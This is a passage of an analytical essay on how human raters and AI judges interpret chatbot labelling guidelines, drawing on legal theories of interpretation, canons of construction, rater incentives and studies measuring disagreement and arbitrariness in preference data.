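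Pojanowski (2026), in *Faces of Formalism*, explains some of the dissatisfaction with textualism by separating people's desire for loyalty to the original source of the law from their desire for predictable, rule-bound decisions. A reader can be loyal to a text that is too vague to make decisions predictable. *Standard Textualism* goes further and argues that modern textualism tends to produce standards, because ordinary language, such as "medical advice", is itself standard-like. Two textualist raters could disagree about the ambulance reply, one calling it advice and the other a referral.

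The argument for purposivism is that it can correct a rule that covers too much or too little. But *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports Schauer's reply that people who look for the best result in every case may make more mistakes overall than people who follow simple wording. Which approach does better depends on the case. Almost any rater can see that someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, but a rater without medical training who tries to judge whether a drug combination is safe may do worse than one who applies the instruction as written.

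### How people read everyday rules

Struchiner and colleagues tested these approaches on volunteers recruited through social media. In the first study, 272 people read about a restaurant that had banned dogs to stop them annoying customers, and judged whether various visitors had broken the rule. For a quiet dog that looked like a toy, 90% said yes, although they thought it hardly bothered anyone. For a robot dog, which they thought much more annoying, only 27% did. Most people therefore followed the wording in these two cases, but only 48% thought a guide dog broke the rule, even though it was clearly a dog.

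The second study covered four rules, including bans on vehicles in a park and shoes in a house. The researchers varied whether each action violated the wording of the rule, its purpose, both or neither. Wearing brand-new, clean shoes indoors violates the wording of a no-shoes rule but not its purpose, which is to keep the floor clean. Walking in with muddy bare feet violates the purpose but not the wording. People judged cases like the clean shoes to be violations about 62% of the time, compared with 22% for cases like the muddy feet. The pattern was the same among participants with legal training.

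Later studies complicate this result. In the third study, separate groups judged 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictated a text message despite a ban on texting at the wheel. Judgments that somebody had broken a rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with the wording (0.55). The fourth study returned to clear-cut cases but varied which questions people answered. When they judged only the violation, or the violation and the wording, their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were almost identical for cases like the clean shoes (3.46) and cases like the muddy feet (3.54). When they also judged whether the person deserved blame, the ratings were 4.58 and 3.45, respectively.

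The extra question probably gave people somewhere else to record their moral view, so they could answer the question about the rule by its wording alone. A labelling form might have the same effect. If raters have one box for "gives medical advice" and another for overall quality, they may tick the medical advice box for the ambulance reply and still score it highly for quality. With a single box, they would have to decide which consideration matters more. Separate boxes give the developer more information, but somebody then has to choose a formula that combines the two without penalising the ambulance reply for its tick.

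*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) compared 15 countries and found that people mostly followed the letter of a rule over its spirit. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries because people in some gave more weight to whether the act was morally wrong. Legal experts set their moral views aside more often than laypeople did. A developer that moves its labelling to another country could therefore get different labels from the same guideline, even if the new raters understand every word.

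People who follow a guideline's wording may still not read it in its everyday sense. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) reports five studies in which 4,365 participants interpreted legal terms with close attention to the kind of text they were reading. A rater might similarly assume that "medical advice" has a special meaning in a company's guideline and look for a definition that doesn't exist.

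### Asking about a feature or about a violation

The question on the form also affects how strictly people apply a rule. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

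One group saw only the three features and said whether each was present. If a participant reported any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged every item. Logically, the two methods should give the same result, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has a forbidden feature.

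Asking about features produced more violations under all four codes. The average excess was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results on 38% of the meal images, and on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the people asked about features disagreed.

Missing context does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers told another group what the judgments were about, for example whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but still asked only about features, and this group's answers also differed significantly from those of people who judged violations. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because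 a mistake could harm somebody, whereas a mistake about a feature only misdescribes the item. They did not test this explanation. It is unclear whether people would be as lenient towards a chatbot's reply, although the gap was large even for school meals, where no one is obviously being accused.

This leniency isn't clearly purposivism, because people who judged violations also reported fewer of the forbidden features, for 11 of the 12 features. They generally said that a dog wasn't large, rather than that it was large but the rule should spare it. A rater who wants to spare the ambulance reply might likewise report that it contains no medical advice. The developer would then see what looks like a literal application of the instruction, and would have no reason to add an exception for emergencies.

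Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested how well they predicted people's judgments of violations. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or to discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small model from feature labels to violation labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

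These were classifiers, not reward models, but chatbot developers use both kinds of question. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters yes-or-no questions such as whether an output contained violent content, while DeepMind asked whether Sparrow had broken a rule. If a developer asks the first kind of question and later treats each "yes" as a breach of policy, the resulting policy will probably be stricter than the one its raters would have applied. Changing "Does this reply contain medical advice?" to "Does this reply break our rule on medical advice?" could make the labels more lenient without any change to the rule.

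### What pay for agreement rewards

The people in these experiments had no reason to care how others answered. Raters often do, because they can lose pay or their job if they disagree with others. Hannikainen and colleagues tested a similar incentive in a two-player game. When players had a reason to match each other's answers but could not communicate, they followed the literal meaning of rules more closely. The researchers propose that the wording is a focal point, an answer that people can expect one another to choose even if they disagree about what is right.

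Applying this to paid raters is an inference, because the players were not labelling a chatbot's replies for a living. But the incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a rater receives a bonus b for matching one randomly chosen peer and expects a share q of peers to read the medical instruction literally. Suppose also that the rater privately thinks the ambulance reply should pass, and that giving this honest answer is worth an amount c to the rater. Marking the reply down earns qb on average, while passing it is worth (1 − q)b + c. The literal label therefore pays better when

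b(2q − 1) > c

If q is 70% and the bonus is 10 cents, the left side is 4 cents. A rater who values honesty at less than 4 cents does better by marking the reply down, regardless of what they think the instruction is for. The incentive is stronger when raters are compared with a majority instead of a single peer. If nine peers choose independently and each has a 70% chance of reading the instruction literally, the majority will read it literally about 90% of the time.

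Agreement targets could have the same effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70% of raters read the guideline literally and 30% are purposivists. The two readings give different labels on 20% of items, and raters match one another 90% of the time on the rest. A literal reader would match a random peer on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of items, and a purposivist on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If the developer dismisses everyone below 80%, it will lose the purposivists and keep the literal readers. Agreement will then rise, and the developer may think its guideline has become clearer.

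How strongly raters favour the literal answer depends on how they expect other raters to answer. In Struchiner and colleagues' restaurant example, if a rater expects peers to answer as the volunteers did, q is 0.90 for the quiet dog, and trying to match them strongly favours the literal answer. For the guide dog, q is 0.48, so trying to match them gives almost no reason to choose either answer. Many raters may be at least as reluctant to penalise the ambulance reply as the volunteers were to apply the rule literally to the guide dog. The wording would have more influence in less dramatic cases, such as a reply that tells a user with a cold to drink plenty of water.

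Communication should weaken the pull too. The players in the game could not talk, whereas the contractors in Cox's report ask one another for advice on Slack. If one explains that the medical instruction is meant to get people to a doctor, everyone can come to expect the answer that serves that purpose. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of raters the same guideline and the same replies, including some like the ambulance and butter examples. They would pay one group a flat rate and the other for matching peers, and allow half of each group to talk.

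Gold labels can reverse the incentive. If the answer key passes the ambulance reply and marks down the butter reply, a literal reader gets both wrong. A few such items in a practice round like DeepMind's could teach raters to look for the aim of an instruction. Raters paid for matching such a key would have a reason to follow an instruction's purpose even if they preferred to read it literally.

This works only if the key includes cases on which the readings differ. Writers who choose gold items because experts easily agree on them will tend to pick items from Hart's core, such as a reply that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat. Both readings mark that reply down, so it can't show which reading a rater is using. Including only the ambulance example may not be enough, because raters could learn a narrow exception for emergencies and still accept the reply about butter.

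Peer agreement can also weaken the effect of gold labels when a developer uses both. Suppose raters cannot tell which items have gold labels, the gold labels always follow the guideline's purpose, and 70% of peers read it literally. If the developer checks a share g of the disputed items against gold labels and the rest against a random peer, a literal reader matches on 0.7(1 − g) of them and a rater who follows the purpose matches on g + 0.3(1 − g). Following the purpose produces more matches only when g exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At a lower share, raters do better by following the wording, even though every gold label rewards the purpose. The threshold would fall if feedback on the gold items persuaded some peers to follow the purpose instead.

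## Canons of interpretation applied to rater instructions

A rater who has decided to follow a guideline's wording, or its purpose, must still settle smaller questions, such as whether a list is complete or which of two conflicting instructions prevails. Courts settle such questions with canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for choosing between readings of a text. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes them as presumptions that the text or its context can rebut. Semantic canons are assumptions about how people use language. Substantive canons favour a particular outcome, as when courts resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Raters sometimes receive instructions that work like substantive canons. For example, MLCommons tells raters not to mark a chatbot reply unsafe merely because they have doubts, which gives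 the reply roughly the same benefit of the doubt that the criminal canon gives a defendant.

### One clause, several canons

Suppose a guideline contains this clause: "Mark as unsafe any reply that helps with firearms, explosives, poisons or other dangerous items, except in news, history or fiction." A user asks how to sharpen a chainsaw, and the chatbot explains.

When a general phrase follows a list of specific things, a canon called *ejusdem generis* limits the phrase to things of the same kind. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) illustrates the canon with a 1931 case about an aeroplane. A federal law punished people who moved stolen cars, trucks, motorcycles or "any other self-propelled vehicle" not designed for rails. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover aircraft, and the list helps to explain why, since everything on it travels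 over land.

To apply this canon to the chainsaw, a rater must decide what firearms, explosives and poisons have in common. If the writers listed them because people use them to hurt others, a crossbow counts and a chainsaw doesn't. If the writers were thinking of things that can kill a careless user, the chainsaw counts too. The canon gives a reason to look for a common feature but no way of choosing one. Under a related canon, *noscitur a sociis*, a rater interprets each word by the words around it. "Poisons" alone would include weedkiller, but next to firearms and explosives it may mean only poisons used against people. The rule would then allow advice on spraying weedkiller on a garden path.

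Other clauses in the guideline can support a wider reading. Courts presume that different terms have different meanings, so if another clause refers to "weapons", "dangerous items" should mean something else, probably a wider category that would include the chainsaw. This presumption depends on careful drafting, though, so it is weak for a guideline in which researchers wrote one clause and a vendor added another.

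Suppose a user asks for a satirical column in which a town council repairs potholes with dynamite, and the reply includes some accurate detail about handling it. The clause makes exceptions for news, history and fiction. Under the canon of negative implication (*expressio unius*), naming some things excludes the others, so satire gets no exception and the rater marks the column unsafe. A rater could still class the column as fiction, but that depends on what "fiction" means. The writers could have prevented the dispute by adding "such as" if the three genres were examples, or "and only" if they were a complete list.

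The scope of the exception also matters. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it. The exception would then cover "other dangerous items" but not firearms, and a history of the musket would be rated unsafe. Under the series-qualifier canon, the phrase applies to the whole list. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has used both canons, and that the choice depends on context, including punctuation. Here, the comma before "except" and common sense both favour applying the exception to the whole list.

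The guideline might also tell raters to prefer replies that are as helpful as possible, like one of the Anthropic principles that He and colleagues quote. When a user asks how to make a rifle fire automatically, the most helpful reply breaks the clause. Courts generally let the specific provision prevail, treating it as an exception to the general one, so the rater should mark the reply unsafe. The canon works here because the helpfulness instruction covers every subject, including the few that the clause covers. If the guideline also said "answer questions about pest control fully" and a user asked about rat poison, each instruction would be specific in its own way, and the canon would not help.

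Finally, a parent writes that a toddler has drunk drain cleaner, and the chatbot replies that the parent should not make the child vomit and should call the emergency services. Read literally, the rule makes this reply unsafe because it helps with poisons. The absurdity doctrine, as He and colleagues describe it, allows courts to disregard or modify a provision when applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse, and marking this reply unsafe would be such a result. If a hunter asks how to store a rifle safely, marking the answer unsafe may be unwise, but it is not absurd, because a developer could reasonably want its chatbot to avoid the subject of guns. A rater who departs from the text only for absurd results would mark that answer unsafe, whereas a purposivist might pass it.

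### Whether ordinary readers follow the canons

Few raters have legal training, so canons would describe how they read instructions only if ordinary people already follow them. Tobia and colleagues tested 14 canons on about 4,500 people in the United States. One group read invented laws, another read a company's rules for its employees, and a third read rules with made-up nouns and verbs. Of the three, the company's rules are the most similar to annotation guidelines.

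In the first two groups, people took a ban on setting off "a rocket" to cover several rockets, and "his form" to include everyone's form. They read "may" as permission and "shall" as a duty. They disagreed more about "or". Many read "property or buildings" as meaning both, and many others read it as meaning one but not both. A rater who reads "or" the second way could doubt whether a historical novel, which is arguably both history and fiction, falls under an exception for "news, history or fiction".

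Tobia and colleagues conclude that people read rules with "an intuitive anti-literalism". This is compatible with the experiments in which most people followed a rule's wording over its purpose, because somebody who takes "his" to include women is not reading it literally but is still following the words as people normally use them, without asking what the rule is for.

### Llewellyn's objection

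Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, made the best-known attack on the canons. Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, argued that there are "two opposing canons on almost every point" and printed 28 pairs of them, arranged like fencing moves as thrust and parry. Three of the pairs apply directly to the invented clause:

| Reply | Canon | Opposing canon |
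|---|---|---|
| How to sharpen a chainsaw | General words after a list cover only things of the same kind, so the reply is safe | The canon is only an aid and should not make a text narrower than its writers intended, so the reply may be unsafe |
| A satirical column about dynamite | Naming one thing excludes others, so the reply is unsafe | The things named may be mere examples, so the reply may be safe |
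| First aid for a poisoned toddler | Plain language must take effect, so the reply is unsafe | Plain language gives way if the result is absurd, so the reply is safe |

A lawyer therefore cannot win an argument with a canon alone. Llewellyn thought the lawyer also had to persuade the court by other means, chiefly by showing that a reading made good sense of the situation. He believed legal texts usually allow several correct readings, and he considered it a mistake, rather than bad faith, to pretend that there was only one. Modern judicial practice gives his objection some support. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* cites research on Supreme Court cases in which the majority and the dissent used the same interpretive tools to defend competing readings.

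Raters could easily do the same, as the American nursing-home inspectors did with their long list of rules. A rater who dislikes the dynamite column can point out that satire isn't on the list, while a colleague who enjoyed it can say the list only gives examples.

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested whether opposed canons really cancel out. Martínez collected 180 real disputes in which a judge had relied on one canon over another and claimed to be following the text's plain meaning, and had 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people read the disputed words. On average, 75 to 80% of them chose the same reading, and the court had chosen the majority's reading in about four cases out of five, so the choice between opposed canons is far from random. Negative implication matched readers' judgments well in the cases where judges had relied on it, but the canon about general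 words after a list and the rule of the last antecedent matched them only inconsistently. On that evidence, a guideline's writers can expect more agreement about the satire example than about the chainsaw example.

Even so, these majorities would be too small for labelling. If every dispute split 75 to 25, two readers picked at random would agree only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Disputes that reach a court are harder than most cases a rater sees, but raters need canons mainly for hard cases.

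A better reply to Llewellyn is that a developer can choose between opposed canons before any case arises. His objection is strongest when readers can pick a canon after seeing its result. The three pairs in the table allow 2³ = 8 combinations. If the guideline's preface says that lists of exceptions are complete and that raters should disregard absurd results, only two combinations remain, and they differ only on the chainsaw. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar justification in law, that canons can give legislators, courts and the people they regulate a stable set of shared background principles.

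A canon in the preface also applies to clauses that nobody has yet had trouble with. This is an advantage over rewriting a single clause, but it is also a danger, so even a well-chosen canon needs a stated scope. If the preface said that *every* list is complete, for example, raters could no longer invent an exception for satire, but they would also treat a list of examples of harm as a full definition and pass a kind of harm that the writers had not thought of.

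### How often five models disagreed

He and colleagues tested whether canons make AI judges more consistent. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, an early list of short principles for its Claude models. Each principle asked a judge to choose the better of two replies, such as the one that most supports freedom and equality. The researchers rewrote each principle as a requirement for a single reply, so this one began "Your response must support and encourage freedom". They randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then answered yes or no to whether each reply complied. The models judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

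For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. But unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5), although any two would agree 77% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters did on InstructGPT.

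Agreement was much lower on two rules. The models failed to agree in 94% of conversations on whether a reply met the rule that it "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and in 86% on whether it showed a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Rewriting the rules from comparisons into requirements probably made this worse. A judge comparing two replies about a spreadsheet formula can rate them the same if neither mentions equality, but a judge asked whether one of them "clearly recognizes" equality has to decide, without guidance from the rule, whether silence breaks it.

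To measure the disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy. If a share p of the judges says that a reply complies, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researchers averaged these values over the conversations. Since a four-to-one split adds about three-quarters as much as a three-to-two split, one model that often disagrees with the others can raise the average a great deal.

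The researchers also tested how models read rules by default. They told each model to read the rules narrowly, as a textualist would, and separately to read them broadly, as a purposivist would. Where the two instructions produced opposite answers, they checked which one matched the answer the model gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading, though to different degrees. The broad reading dominated entirely on the rule about minimising existential risks for humanity, but most models read a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly. A broad reading can be stricter or more lenient than a narrow one. If a developer gives no instruction about interpretation, its choice of model still affects how the rules are read.

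### What naming a canon changed

The researchers then gave the five models one of twelve interpretive strategies at a time. Two were the narrow and broad readings. The other ten came from canons in *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The table gives the average entropy for some of them on the five most disputed rules:

| Strategy | Few assumptions about the user | Equality | Caution | Humanity's benefit | Human control |
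|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Negative implication | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Every word adds meaning | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Make the parts compatible | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Same word, same meaning | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

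Average disagreement was lower than with no strategy in 55 of the 60 combinations of twelve strategies and five rules, though some of the differences were tiny. No strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication cut disagreement about the equality rule by almost a third but had no effect on the caution rule. A developer would therefore have to test canons on its own rules before adopting any.

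Averages can also hide new disagreements. For each strategy, He and colleagues compared the drop in entropy on conversations where the models had disagreed with the rise on conversations where they had been unanimous. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only the canon that every word adds meaning produced a drop larger than the rise. Average entropy for that rule still fell under all twelve strategies, because unanimous conversations were so rare that the rise hardly affected the average.

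The canons themselves may not have produced the improvement. "Same word, same meaning" reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.50 on the rule "Your response must demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control", but no significant word in that rule appears twice, so the canon does not apply. Only the prompts that named a strategy warned the models that many rules contain ambiguities for the judge to resolve. Some of the gain may come from this warning, or from any extra instruction that makes the models deliberate in the same way. A fairer comparison would give the models the same warning with an irrelevant strategy.

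Restricting judges to fewer strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues also argue that it cannot, because there are fewer readings to choose from. If eleven strategies lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", the entropy is 0.41 bits, but if a developer permits only two strategies and they disagree, it rises to 1 bit. The reply to Llewellyn needs the same qualification, because agreeing on canons in advance helps only if those canons support the same reading or the developer also specifies which of them prevails.

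### A clearer rule that asks for less

In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the strategies fixed and changed the rules. A single Qwen model judged replies under each of the twelve strategies, standing in for twelve readers. The researchers picked the five rules on which these readings differed most and trained a smaller model to rewrite them. They rewarded it for making the twelve readings agree and for staying close to the original wording. They then measured entropy on 5,000 conversations that were not used in training.

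| Original requirement, shortened | Selected rewrite, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
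| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve readers, a lone dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41, so an average of 0.027 amounts to one dissenter in about one of every fifteen conversations. That is a large improvement for such a small edit.

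The rewritten torture rule increases agreement between raters partly by requiring less. Under the original rule, a literal reader could fail a reply containing a lemon cake recipe because it does nothing to oppose torture, while a purposive reader would pass it because the subject never came up. Under the rewrite, both would pass it because the recipe doesn't condone torture. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this change alone could remove much of the disagreement.

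But the two versions also differ where torture *is* the subject. A user might ask whether guards were right to keep prisoners awake for a week, and the chatbot might list the arguments on each side without taking a position. That reply breaks a duty to oppose cruelty, but it would probably satisfy the rewritten rule because it doesn't clearly promote or condone anything. A model trained on labels from the new rule could learn to be neutral about torture, and its developer couldn't detect this from the entropy figure. One passage in the paper says the rewrite added a duty to denounce, but the rules printed with their entropies show that it removed one.

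The rewrites for privacy and freedom of thought also replace a duty to respect something with a ban on violating it. Such bans are easier to apply consistently because most replies already comply. As an extreme example, the rule "Your response must contain at least one word" would have almost zero entropy. Entropy measures whether readers agree, so it cannot distinguish a clearer rule from one that excludes fewer replies.

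Because rewriting could change a rule's meaning, he and his colleagues asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the original. A score of 1 meant that it had mostly kept the meaning, −1 that it had significantly changed it, and 0 that the person was unsure. The selected torture rewrite averaged 0.43. Since a majority approved of it, one or two of the seven must have thought that it had significantly changed the meaning. A stricter rewrite, under which a reply must "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, scored 1.00. The researchers selected for low entropy among the rewrites that most of the seven accepted, so they chose a more consistent version over the one that everyone considered faithful.

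The researchers also tried revising the rules without the human check. They prompted a model to rewrite them and chose the version with the lowest entropy in each round. This turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the seven people gave this rewrite an average score of −0.86.

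He and colleagues accept that better consistency does not guarantee that a rule still matches its writers' intent. They also call their choice of twelve strategies ad hoc, note that they used conversations from only one source, and concede that a rule's writers sometimes want ambiguity. Another limit is that using one model as twelve readers can miss disagreements between models. The five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other, yet it was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model applied the twelve strategies. A rule rewritten until one model's twelve readings agree might therefore still be read differently by five models, or five people.

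*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in courts. When a judge asks a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", the answer can look factual while omitting the competing readings at issue in the dispute. A rewritten guideline can likewise hide other readings from raters. Those who see only "do not promote or condone" have no reason to suspect that an earlier version called for opposition, and the developer may conclude from their high agreement that the rule always meant this.

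The human check could be made stronger with little extra work. People who are asked to compare two sentences have to imagine a case in which the sentences differ, and one or two of the seven apparently did. The developer could instead apply both versions to the same conversations, pick out the replies that pass one and fail the other, and ask the rule's writers which label they want. For the torture rule, the writers would then see the neutral answer about sleepless prisoners before any model was trained on it.

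## What raters do when the guideline is silent or contradicts itself

Canons of interpretation help a rater choose between readings of a provision. They help less when no provision covers the case, or when two provisions support different replies and the guideline doesn't rank them. Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does in that position, and their disagreement bears on whether a rater can be wrong when no provision settles the label.

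### Hart and Dworkin on discretion

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that legal rules sometimes don't settle a case. The judge then has discretion and makes new law, much as a legislator would but on a smaller scale. Hart expected judges to have general reasons for their decisions, but since the existing law doesn't supply the answer, a judge who decided the other way would not be making a legal mistake.

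Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, thought the law still bound judges in such cases. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889), in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him property in a will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. For Dworkin, a rule either applies or doesn't, whereas judges have to weigh a principle against other principles. They can do this badly, so they can reach the wrong answer even where no rule decides the case.

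Suppose a guideline covers only accuracy and harm, and a user asks for a wedding toast. One reply teases the groom and the other is sentimental. On Hart's view, neither label is correct, and a rater who picks one is making a small policy decision. Dworkin would tell the rater to consider the purpose of the existing provisions. If they all seem to aim at meeting the user's needs, and the user mentioned that the groom hates being teased, then the sentimental toast is better, and a rater who prefers the teasing one has made a mistake.

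The two views also differ on whether it is fair to test candidates against gold labels. On Hart's view, a developer that fails a candidate over the toast is punishing them for not predicting a rule it had yet to write. On Dworkin's view, the test is fair if the guideline's principles are coherent enough to yield an answer. But Dworkin was describing legal systems with a long record of decisions. A guideline that a research team drafted in a few weeks and a vendor then extended may lack the principles needed to choose between toasts. Dworkin's view is still useful advice for raters because it gives them something to look for besides their own taste.

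### Measuring how raters use their latitude

Buyl and colleagues propose a way to measure discretion. For each pair of replies, they ask which reply, if either, each principle on a list favours. The pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different replies, and indifference if every principle favours neither.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs under the principles "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "refer to experts", and 40 pairs show consensus, 18 conflict and 42 indifference. If the rater chooses against the consensus in 6 of the 40, the rater's arbitrariness is 6/40, or 15%. Supremacy is how often the rater sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. If all 18 conflicts set "avoid harm" against "be helpful", and the rater sides with "avoid harm" in 12, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 12/18,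 or 0.67.

To put all the principles on one scale, Buyl and colleagues borrow the method used to rate chess players. They give each principle a weight *w*, chosen so that the following formula fits the rater's record as closely as possible:

P(rater sides with A over B) = σ(w_A − w_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Llama 2 loss. If a rater sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in two-thirds of their conflicts, the two rules' weights differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. If "be helpful" also beat "refer to experts" two-thirds of the time, the weights of "avoid harm" and "refer to experts" would differ by about 1.39, and the formula would predict that the rater sides with "avoid harm" in 80% of the conflicts between those two.

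Researchers can compare two raters by ranking the principles according to the priority each rater gives them. The discrepancy between the raters is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. Three principles form three pairs, so raters who disagree only about whether harm or helpfulness comes first have a discrepancy of 33%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

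Although Buyl and colleagues cite Dworkin, their measures fit Hart's view better. Under these measures, a rater is at fault only for opposing a consensus, never for how they resolve a conflict. A follower of Dworkin would also want to know whether the harm was slight in the six conflicts decided in favor of "be helpful", which a supremacy of 0.67 doesn't show.

### What they found in two datasets

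Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons from Peking University. They took their 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment in drafting principles with public input, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which reply better fit each principle.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, and each principle was neutral in more than half of all pairs. In one conflict from Anthropic's data, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some to apply for a job as a lawyer. One reply offered to help fix the CV. The other asked whether the CV was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. GPT-4o judged that "be helpful" favoured the offer and "prioritize common good" favoured the question. The human rater chose the question.

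Human raters went against a consensus in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. The table compares the raters with reward models and language models. Discrepancy is how much a model's ranking of the principles differs from the human raters' ranking.

| Judge | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
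| Two reward models trained on each dataset | 21.8–22.9% | 13.1–13.6% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 44% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did and went against the consensus slightly less often, perhaps because training averages out some of the raters' one-off choices. The language models trained with those reward models differed much more from the raters. On Anthropic's data, Llama's discrepancy went from 69% to 71% after RLHF and Mistral's from 39% to 44%, but both changes were within the margin of error.

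Buyl and colleagues tested the language models by asking which of two replies was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write replies. A model could write in line with the raters' priorities and still be a poor judge, so the results don't establish that RLHF fails to pass on those priorities. Llama's 67% is worse than a coin toss, but the large margin of error suggests that Llama gave a definite answer on few of the pairs.

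Anthropic's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Free speech was almost bound to rank low, though Buyl and colleagues regard its rank as a failure to protect a fundamental right. The raters' task was to identify the more harmful reply, and the principle that Buyl and colleagues used protects speech "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content".

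### How far to trust the 28.9%

Buyl and colleagues chose their 21 principles after the labelling was finished, so the raters never saw them. The raters mostly followed their own intuitions, as Anthropic had asked. "Arbitrariness" is therefore a harsh name for how often they departed from the principles' consensus. They had agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so 71% agreement with the consensus is not especially low, though pairs on which the principles agree are probably easier to judge.

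The difference between the datasets fits this explanation. PKU's raters worked with 19 categories of harm and had to rank a reply that was safe in every category above one that wasn't. Anthropic gave its workers much less structure and, as Coyne notes, banned only a few of them, for very poor work.

GPT-4o's part in the study is another weakness, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Its own arbitrariness is below 1% because it was mostly agreeing with itself. If GPT-4o picks the wrong side of a consensus at rate *o*, and raters truly oppose the consensus at rate *e*, the measured rate is

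e(1 − o) + o(1 − e)

provided that the two kinds of error are independent. With a measured rate of 28.9%, an error rate of 10% for GPT-4o would put the raters' true rate at about 24%, and an error rate of 20% would put it at about 15%. Moderate errors by GPT-4o would therefore lower the figure without explaining it away.

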